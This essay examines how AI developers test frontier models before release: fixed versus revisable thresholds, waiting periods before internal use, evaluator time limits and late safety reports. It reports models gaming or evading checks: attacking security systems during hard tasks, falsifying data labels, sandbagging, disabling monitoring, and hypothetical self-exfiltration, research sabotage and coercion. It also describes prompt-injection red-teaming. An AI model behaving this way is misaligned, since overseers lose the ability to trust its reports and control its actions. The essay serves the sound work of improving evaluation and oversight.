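One objection to fixing tests before release is that fixed standards become wrong as knowledge grows, and the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic's experience. The company's 2023 policy required it to use prespecified evaluations. It dropped that requirement in October 2024, explaining that such tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had come to believe that this ability, at the level it first chose, did not call for them.

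The 2023 policy also included a sixfold safety margin to allow for a model's abilities growing between rounds of tests. Anthropic later concluded that nobody could yet predict how large the margin should be. By December 2025, all twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had provided for revising their policies.

In the example of 1,000 releases, up-to-date tests flagged 16 of the 20 dangerous models, but staff excused four of those results, so eight dangerous models were released. If the company had instead kept strictly to an old test that flagged only 12, eight would still have been released, even with no results excused. Fixing the test helps only if using an outdated test lets through fewer additional dangerous models than favourable readings would.

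A developer can reduce that loss by fixing different things for different lengths of time. It can describe the dangerous ability years ahead, then choose the exact tasks and scores for each model a few weeks before testing it. It can tighten a standard at once if it learns something alarming, but apply any loosening only to the next model, so that loosening a rule would not help staff with the current launch. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a revision on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change a rule and use the new one on the same day.

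With those arrangements, the objection still applies to tests that a company writes years before the model exists and then refuses to change. It is much weaker against fixing the tests for one model shortly before its results arrive, since knowledge rarely changes that much in a few weeks. But delaying every loosening means that if a threshold turns out to be plainly too strict, the company will have to hold back a safe model or spend money on safeguards it doesn't need.

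### Irreversible harm and gradual release

OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other things, the harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Withdrawing a model after an accident doesn't undo an attack or erase instructions that a user has already copied.

A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers could not reliably get dangerous help from a model. Anthropic added in a footnote that releasing the weights might make this test difficult or impossible to pass, because users could probably remove the safeguards with further training. A developer that releases weights therefore has to rely much more on what capability evaluations show the model can do without safeguards.

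The main objection is that developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn from tests. OpenAI has long argued for what it calls iterative deployment, the release of successive models to learn from each. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) credited this practice with improving the company's safety systems. The reasoning is that people find unexpected uses, abuses and faults while models are still weak enough for the damage to be small. A company that waited for a complete set of tests would miss those lessons, and might then release a far stronger model with less experience.

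OpenAI's later record offers some support for this. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it reports strengthening its safeguards with each launch since. For Astra, it planned to give a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber abilities, then widen access for defensive work.

Real use is also much better than testing at exposing rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of every 100,000. In 1,000 independent test runs, the developer has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If customers give the model a million similar tasks a day, the failure will occur about ten times a day. No threshold the developer fixed for those 1,000 runs could have prevented these failures.

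But companies can learn from use only if the early mistakes are survivable, so they can rely on it less as a model's abilities become more dangerous. In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but concedes that new kinds of severe harm may require significant safeguards before anyone has suffered them.

Gradual release is also compatible with fixed thresholds. A company can state beforehand what it must see among the first thousand customers before it admits the next hundred thousand, and what would make it withdraw the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required staff to specify in advance, for models under ASL-3, what evidence from monitoring would show that a deployed system was within the accepted range of risk. A developer that plans to publish weights can do something similar by first offering the model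 through its own interface for a few months.

OpenAI's argument gives developers good reason not to treat tests before release as conclusive, especially for alignment, but it doesn't justify leaving their thresholds undecided. Staff who monitor a model in use also have to decide which incidents are serious, and by then the company has customers and revenue to lose.

### Holding developers to a stated standard

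Almost every change described above is public because a company had written down the earlier rule. In 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its first policy, such as finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running some tests that did not establish the sixfold margin. These lapses were minor, but anyone could recognise them because the policy contained numbers. Anthropic then replaced several of the numbers with general requirements. It had practical reasons to do so, but an outsider would find it harder to show that the company had broken a general requirement.

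Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. Some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. The researchers argue that if a company keeps no log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is adapting to new knowledge or lowering its standards.

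However, outsiders can hold a developer to account to some extent even without a standard stated beforehand. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the company publishes reports on the risks of its models and, in certain circumstances, must have outside experts review them. The reviewers see a version with few or no redactions and may publish their disagreements. They can object to bad reasoning even if Anthropic promised nothing in advance, but they can't then show that it broke its word, so the argument becomes one about whose judgement is better. Anthropic points out that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

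### Training towards a known test

Once a company has stated its test, its staff can train the model towards it, and the effect depends on what the test measures. On a capability evaluation, a model that has practised the questions will look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, which scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the flaws in training, so staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On an alignment evaluation, practice makes a model look safer than it is, so it may pass when it should fail.

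*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports evidence of this from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in an alignment test improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits. Other training carried over better to unfamiliar situations. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why.

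A company can get a false pass without training on the test. Suppose it has ten checkpoints, each of which cheats on 2 per cent of tasks, and its threshold allows no more than one case of cheating in 200 runs. Each checkpoint has about a 9 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent and the company releases whichever checkpoint does best, it has about a 61 per cent chance of finding one that passes. If it then tested that checkpoint again on fresh cases, the checkpoint would have only about a 9 per cent chance of passing.

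The best reply is therefore to publish the question, the scoring rule and the threshold, but keep the test cases from the people who train the model. The company also needs a separate audit with its own threshold. If the audit has no threshold, staff can treat a good score on the known test as the result and leave a bad audit for later study.

This reply deals fairly well with memorised answers, but less well with training on the same kind of situation. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI built a test in which a model facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of tests when run without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI had put particular effort into training Astra to respect security restrictions. The improvement may be general, but the test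 resembles what the company was training for, so quite different audits would be better evidence. The objection still applies to alignment evaluations, even when every case is new.

### A threshold that rewards not looking

If a bad result will delay a launch, staff have a reason not to find one. They might give the model poor tools, give up early on finding better prompts, or avoid the situations in which they expect it to misbehave. A strict threshold can make this worse, because a bad result then does the company more harm.

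Tests can underestimate a model's abilities without any deliberate deception. When Anthropic reviewed its tests in 2024, it found that some lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, and there is no sign that staff held back on purpose. A fixed procedure can also push effort in the wrong direction. Anthropic found that its rule of testing every three months led teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and it extended the interval to six months.

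The best answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer, as in Anthropic's 2025 rule that staff must treat a model as over the threshold unless they can show otherwise. A company that doesn't test its model then has no evidence that the model is below the threshold, so it must add the safeguards. OpenAI did something similar on 7 August, when it tightened its controls because it could not rule out the Critical level.

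A rule that requires safeguards unless staff can rule out a danger becomes more burdensome as models improve. Once models pass most of the quick tests, staff can no longer rule out the danger for any new model, so every new model needs the safeguards. The company then has less reason to avoid the test and more reason to rewrite the rule.

The burden is even harder to meet for alignment, because test runs without misbehaviour show only that misbehaviour is rare in the situations tested. If the developer chooses those situations, it can meet even a strict threshold by leaving out the ones that worry it. An external evaluator could choose some of the situations and keep them secret from the developer until the test begins.

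## Which use of a model the tests must come before

"Before release" is an ambiguous deadline, because a company could finish its tests before it trains the model further, before its own staff use it, before selected customers get it, or before general release. A company that tests a model for a month just before the public launch has tested it before release, even if its engineers had already worked with it all summer. The right deadline depends on who or what could do harm, and how early.

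### Harm before the public has the model

In January 2025, many developers' safety policies concentrated on tests before public release. METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argued that this was too late for some serious risks. A powerful model can hurt outsiders while only its developer has it. Testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars that need crash tests and toys that could be choking hazards. It also suits AI if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption.

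Thieves who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. A company can end misuse by cutting off access to a model, but METR pointed out that the weights could still be stolen, because the company still has them. Security therefore has to be ready when the weights first exist, before the finished model can be tested. The company must use forecasts, earlier models and early checkpoints to judge how much security it needs. METR urged developers to make such forecasts and to avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle.

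Employees could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. If the company evaluates the model's capabilities before giving them access, it can learn how much damage they could do, and use that to decide who gets access and what to log. If it runs the same test two months after they get access, it can only learn what they might already have done.

The model itself could also do harm. For example, METR described an AI agent that sabotages research, copies its own weights off the company's hardware, or recruits human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR thought a model might do such things even during training.

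METR asked for less than these arguments might suggest. At a minimum, it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before *widespread* internal use. For misaligned agents, it recommended better monitoring and other controls, but it did not say when developers should run alignment evaluations. It still considered tests before public release necessary.

METR listed itself and the UK's AI Security Institute among the evaluators whose past work had focused on tests before deployment. In October 2026 the institute said that risks now emerge during development. The Hugging Face break-in supports that view because it happened during a test. Even testing is a use of the model that can cause damage, so the model has to be contained before testing begins.

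Still, a developer that allowed no internal use until every test was finished would lose the chance to learn from real work. METR's word "widespread" allows a compromise: a few closely monitored employees could use the model first, and the rest could get it once the test results meet a standard the company set beforehand. This addresses the risk of misalignment better than the risk of theft, because someone can steal a model's weights even if few people use it.

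### Anthropic's wait, delay and pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also called for "wise use of the time we gain". The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development.

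The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei's proposal, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), describes a spectrum. At one end, companies already have models write code for filtering data. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. To stay away from that extreme, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

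For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls the delay an experiment and a small first step.

The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular security incident or concern prompted the delay. Separately, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

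While pretraining is delayed, the company has no new model to test, but it can finish its defences against theft before there are new weights to steal, as METR's argument requires. Staff could also use those weeks to write the tests and thresholds for the coming model, before there are any scores that someone might want to defend.

The pause in releases gives testers more time with finished models and protects the public from misuse by customers. It doesn't by itself stop employees from using those models, so the internal risks that METR described remain.

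The 14-day wait restricts internal use for only one purpose. Anthropic's promise, as worded, allowed staff to use the model for other work, such as payroll, from the first day. A model that steals data or copies itself could do so during that work too.

### When the clock starts, and what can continue

Anna Wang (2026) proposes a broader rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would send an auditor a fingerprint of each checkpoint, and the developer's staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed.

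In December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would legally require a wait from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026).

| Proposal | Length | Start of the clock | Uses allowed during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline for a law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | Anything except improving future frontier models |
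| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | After training | Anything except research to make future models more capable |
| Wang's rule | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | Filing of the fingerprint | Safety testing and further training of the same weights |
| SB 27 | Not yet set | Last change to the weights | Training, evaluation, service to customers, safety and security work |

The starting point matters because training rarely ends at one clear moment. Suppose a company saves a checkpoint on 1 March, trains it further and saves a better one on 31 March. If a 60-day waiting period starts with the earlier checkpoint, staff can use the better one on 30 April, when testers have had it for only 30 days. If the period starts with the better one, staff must wait until 30 May.

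SB 27 counts the 60 days from the last change to the weights, so the wait applies to the exact model that staff will use. If testers find on day 50 that the model cheats and the company retrains it, the 60 days begin again. The retrained model does need testing, but restarting the count gives staff a reason to leave a minor fault alone. Wang mentions the option of starting the count at any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the company finally deploys. Someone would then have to define similarity beforehand, or staff in a hurry could stretch the term.

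Wang considered also blocking further training during the wait, but rejected this for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if each one halted training. Research into better methods would also continue during the pause, so the next run could produce a larger jump in ability.

Because training can continue under Wang's rule, a developer could file a new checkpoint every week. After the initial wait, its staff would get a new model every week. Each model would be slightly old because of the required wait, but the staff would never have to stop working.

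Someone must also decide which models have to wait. Amodei's outline covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's promise covers those that advance the frontier. Both therefore depend on a capability evaluation, and a developer in a hurry would want a low score. Wang would penalise a developer that wrongly declared a model exempt, and would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait. That comparison makes it harder to avoid the rule by improving in small steps. Suppose a gain of five points on a capability index counts as substantial, and a company improves its model by three points at a time. The first step is exempt, but the second brings the total gain to six points, so the company has to wait.

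Exemptions can defeat the purpose of a wait. SB 27 covers only models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Lifland and colleagues think that training methods are probably improving so fast that a new model below that threshold could outperform larger, older models that have already completed a wait of several months. A company could then avoid the wait by doing its research with the smaller model. The bill also lets customers use a new model immediately, so a start-up could do AI research with it, and the results might reach the developer.

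Some exemptions are easier to defend. Wang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency, for example when a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained another that could counter it. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission.

### Proving which checkpoint the company tested

Without a record, a developer could test one checkpoint and give its staff another. Wang's fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, like the one that can protect a test file, but calculated from the weights. The developer sends the hash to the auditor, who records the date but doesn't need to see the weights. When the wait is over, an inspector calculates the hash of the model that staff are using. If it matches the hash on file, the weights have not changed since the recorded date.

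A matching hash doesn't show that anyone tested the model. Showing that would require test records with the same hash and some way for the auditor to check that the results came from that model. The hash covers only the weights, so the company would also have to register the tools and prompts.

A company could also show an inspector one model while its employees quietly used another on different machines. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to address part of this problem, in which the company commits to a model and then produces a cryptographic proof that a given response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that each proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as the response alone, so proving every response would be impractical. If an auditor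 picked one logged response in a thousand and asked for proof, the total computation would rise by about 7 to 10 per cent.

Even that would cover only responses in the log. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a regulator cannot verify a delay to internal deployment without audited records of how the company uses its computing power, because the company could run the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. SB 27 would require independent checks of such records only from October 2028, 18 months after its limits take effect.

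### How much time a wait would gain

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how long such rules would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their model, a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

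A simplified example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose a company needs 100 days of research with its newest model to produce the next one, and the newest model makes research 10 per cent faster than the previous one. If staff must use the older model for the first 60 days, they do about 55 days' worth of work and finish about five days late. If the newest model doubles the speed of research, the same wait makes them 30 days late. The delays add up over successive models, so the total can exceed the length of a single wait. Each wait also causes a longer delay as AI does more of the research.

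Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland suspects that figure is slightly too low.

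These medians are uncertain, and the two sets of estimates do not confirm each other, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Lifland's analysis. If newer models speed up research much more than the group expects, waits will lose more time than either set of estimates suggests. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

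Amodei argued in September that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waits now offered would not add that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise "lame" and assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

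Amodei's defence is that a delay sets a company back a lot in a close race. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial". This argument supports a short voluntary wait better than a short legally required one, because a law would delay American rivals too. But a law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

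Lifland likes the idea of waiting periods but wants longer ones, and disagrees with Amodei about the larger plan. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such a deal. If China refused, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

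Lifland also favours a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), which Lifland published with a colleague, judges caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better, and a combination to be best. A cap slows research at once, while a wait has more effect later, when AI does most of the research. But a cap doesn't set a date by which anyone must test a particular model.

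Most of this criticism concerns waits as a way to slow AI down, but a wait can be useful for testing even if it does little to slow progress. Under a 60-day rule, testers get 60 days with each covered model before it helps to build the next, whether the rule delays superintelligence by four months or not at all. However, models may arrive faster than testers can handle. If a company files a new one every 30 days, testers will always have two to test at once.

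### Public release before use in research

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel counters that a company should release a model to the public before using it in AI research. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton (2026) similarly argues that developers should be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research. The public would then know what AI could do, and companies would have no secret lead to fuel the race. Brinton adds that the rule would not reduce companies' revenue much, but concedes that it would not slow development enough on its own.

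Brinton estimated the size of the secret lead from a METR chart of Anthropic's models. Between late February and late September 2026, the models that most Anthropic employees could use scored about five points higher on a capability index than the public ones.

The rule is attractive for testing because it needs no new deadline. Every test that a company must finish before public release would also come before research use. If Anthropic followed the rule during its current pause, it could not use any new advanced model for research until the pause ended, which might take far longer than 14 days.

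But passing the tests for public release doesn't show that a model is safe to use for research. Filters that stop customers from getting help with a weapon wouldn't prevent an agent with access to its successor's training code from tampering with it. The company would need separate alignment evaluations for research use that give the model realistic chances to sabotage the work. Conversely, a model that is too good at hacking for general release might be reasonably safe in a sealed environment, where researchers could use it to improve defences.

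The rule could also increase the pressure to launch. A late release already costs a company sales, and under this rule it would hold up research too. Staff who wanted the new model for their own work would have another reason to read a doubtful result favourably.

### What testers could do in the time

The length of a wait limits which tests a company can run. In 14 days it can run thousands of short tasks in parallel, red-team the model and try several kinds of elicitation. It can't repeat the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which would barely fit into 60 days even if the company had already recruited the participants and registered the plan.

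With more computing power, testers can run more copies of a model, which helps them find a fault that appears once in 10,000 short tasks. But if a fault appears only after an agent has worked on one project for three weeks, a 14-day wait is too short however many copies they run. Wang expects such faults to become more common as models work on longer tasks, keep memories and operate in groups, and gives this as a reason to lengthen the wait over time.

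If staff spend five days of a 14-day wait choosing tasks and arguing about thresholds, they have only nine left for testing. They could make nearly all of these decisions while the model is still in training. A fixed minimum wait removes one reason to rush the tests, because finishing them early no longer brings the start date forward.

A wait does not guarantee any of this work. If a rule required only a wait, a company could comply without touching the model, and it could start using the model afterwards even if tests had found a problem. Amodei's outline addresses this with separate requirements. Companies would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training or internal deployment, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk were unacceptable.

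Amodei wants a well-defined process for such decisions, so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland supports the power to block but thinks disputes over judgement are hard to avoid because people know so little about assessing these risks. Before a wait begins, officials could narrow those disputes by naming some of the results that would extend it. They could, for example, require another 30 days if an agent disabled its monitoring even once, and leave less clear findings to a panel.

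## When developers have tested and released since 2023

Proposals for waiting periods are recent. From 2023 to the autumn of 2026, each developer decided how long outsiders could test a model before its release. The testing periods that companies or evaluators disclosed usually lasted between three days and four weeks.

### How long outsiders had

Most of the dates below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some rows may contain errors. The row for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms the three weeks for GPT-5. OpenAI described the versions of o3 in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI-risk nonprofit.

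| Model | Release | External evaluator | Time with the model | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Not stated; recruiting began about 7 months before release | Early checkpoints |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | A February 2024 checkpoint |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Recruited red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release (inferred) | Successive snapshots |
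| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Pre-release model |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | Early checkpoints and launch candidates |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting up to 4 weeks before release | First checkpoint supplied on 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | An early snapshot |
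| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | First checkpoint supplied on 4 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Pre-release model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Pre-release model |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | A near-final version |

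These rows are not a representative sample. Many other models had outside tests of undisclosed length, and it is hard to guess whether those tests were generally longer or shorter than the ones listed. A company might publish a long test period because it looks good, while an evaluator might mention a short one to explain why its conclusions are weak.

The figures also measure different things. GPT-4's seven months are counted from when OpenAI began looking for testers, so the figure is a poor guide to how long any tester had the model. A tester who gets access a week before launch has less than a week for testing, because connecting software and writing up results take some of that time. For o3, OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks would match if OpenAI counted only working days.

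The testing periods in the table rose and fell rather than declining steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute had under a week, then eight days, then three working days with successive Claude models. Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January, but gave no formal assessment, partly because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

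Evaluators given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can run tests they already have and try common ways of prompting the model, but they usually don't have time to design a new test, build special software for it or repeat failed runs.

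Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could partly compensate for a short testing period by giving testers deeper access. For example, testers who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers need fewer samples for a reliable estimate. But testers with only a few days may not have time to read a large file of background information, so the company can't make up for every lost day by handing over more documents.

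### GPT-5, from first checkpoint to release

The record of testing and release dates for GPT-5 is unusually complete. miclchen reports that METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The four weeks from first checkpoint to release contain 20 working days, the minimum that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most such tests.

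METR tested whether GPT-5 could greatly speed up AI research, sabotage that research or survive on its own outside OpenAI's control. These dangers can arise from internal use or theft, so METR noted in the GPT-5 system card that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have passed before it got access to the model.

METR had 22 days to test GPT-5, from 10 July to 1 August, which was enough to run its existing tests. It estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5 was 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR also used another AI model to check GPT-5's reasoning in 789 runs for signs of deliberate failure, and found no clear evidence of it.

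METR couldn't see some of what it needed to know from outside OpenAI, so it gave the company a checklist of questions, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide information. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), although METR had to take those answers largely on trust.

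Other testers found problems that OpenAI could fix quickly. Two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI updated its safeguards before release but left some work for later. It counted more than 400 outside testers and more than 5,000 hours of work across all its red-teaming of GPT-5. That averages about 12 hours per person, which is enough time to try many attacks but too little to pursue one difficult project for long.

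In three weeks, METR could not do everything it thought stronger models would need. It had no rigorous defence against a model that deliberately underperformed, though it thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to be able to do this undetected. For models closer to a dangerous level, it suggested more targeted tests and further training to bring out hidden abilities.

After METR shared its preliminary results on Friday 1 August, OpenAI had three full working days before launch day. That is enough time for a company to adjust a filter, switch off a tool, check a surprising number or postpone the launch, but not to retrain the model and repeat the tests. If retraining had taken a week and METR had then repeated its three weeks of work, the release would have slipped to about 29 August. METR's results were reassuring, so OpenAI did not have to decide whether to delay the release for retraining.

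METR concluded that its findings on GPT-5 would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. Even a late test of GPT-5 could therefore give some assurance about its successor before anyone had trained it. That assurance no longer applies if the next improvement is larger than expected, and finding that out requires measuring the new model.

By 2026 OpenAI had moved some of its tests earlier. For Astra, it introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could use the model as a coding agent. Outside testers still had little time. Apollo had three days, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, but Apollo did not treat the model's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about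 alignment, partly because the test period was short. The UK institute built a new test based on recent incidents, but could not finish testing how easily others could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent.

### Press reports of rushed testing

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had completed their tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week, and that some of them had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

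In April 2025, a few days before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had previously taken months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

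Both accounts relied heavily on unnamed sources, but they are compatible with the published dates. Outside red-teamers could have had access to GPT-4o for ten weeks while the company's staff had one week for a specific set of tests. METR could have had access to o3 for 15 days while another group had five days.

OpenAI's answer is persuasive for tests made up of thousands of short tasks, since a company can run those overnight. It is less persuasive for discoveries like the one the GPT-4 tester described, because automation speeds up existing tests, but a person may need weeks with a model to realise that a test is missing.

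### Safety reports published after the model

A company can test a model on time and still publish the results late. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days later. Outside red-teaming continued until late June, about six weeks after the launch. OpenAI had released the text and image features first and held back the new voice mode, which may explain some of the later work, but not why people using the text features had to wait until August for the full report.

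Evaluators' reports can be late too. According to the list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR published its findings on GPT-4o on 7 August 2024. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and METR published its findings on it that April. Its reports on o1-preview and GPT-5 came out on the day each model was released.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, a short report on the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google said that it had tested the model for safety but had not yet published a card because the release was experimental. But the public could already use the model, and calling a release experimental does not make misuse less harmful. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later.

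When a company publishes its report weeks after the model, readers can't tell which results it had on launch day or whether it chose its thresholds afterwards. A company that needs time to edit its report could publish a cryptographic hash of the results and thresholds at launch. Readers could then check that they match those in the later report.

A report published on time may still change. On 24 April 2026, more than eight months after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI added a section to the model's card about monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI also revised the Astra card within a week of launch to explain which alignment tests staff had built after training. It later corrected some health scores because it had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI lists the Astra changes with their dates, so readers can see that the explanation was missing at launch.

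### The version tested and the version shipped

Outsiders often test a slightly different model from the one customers get, because training can continue after they receive a checkpoint. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, along with a "railfree" version.

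A model's test results can change with its settings even when its weights stay the same. OpenAI tested GPT-5's dangerous abilities at a higher level of verbosity than customers could select. It also sold a version that uses more computing power to follow several lines of reasoning at once. It did not repeat its general safety tests on that version because it considered the existing results a good guide. It did repeat the biological tests, since GPT-5 was already near the threshold and the extra computing power could raise its scores.

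A longer test period can make the mismatch worse. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during 20 working days, so testers who start early may finish with careful results about an outdated version. Testers could do most of the work on an early checkpoint and repeat a smaller set of tasks on the final one. They could choose those tasks in advance and decide how large a change in score would require a full retest.

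Repeating the tests matters more for alignment evaluations than for capability evaluations. Developers often use the last rounds of training to change how a model behaves, so a cheating rate measured three weeks earlier may be out of date even if the model's capabilities have barely changed. Only another test can show whether the rate has risen or fallen.

### Before and after safeguards

Readers also need to know whether a model was tested with or without its safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that either result alone can mislead, and work through the four combinations of results.

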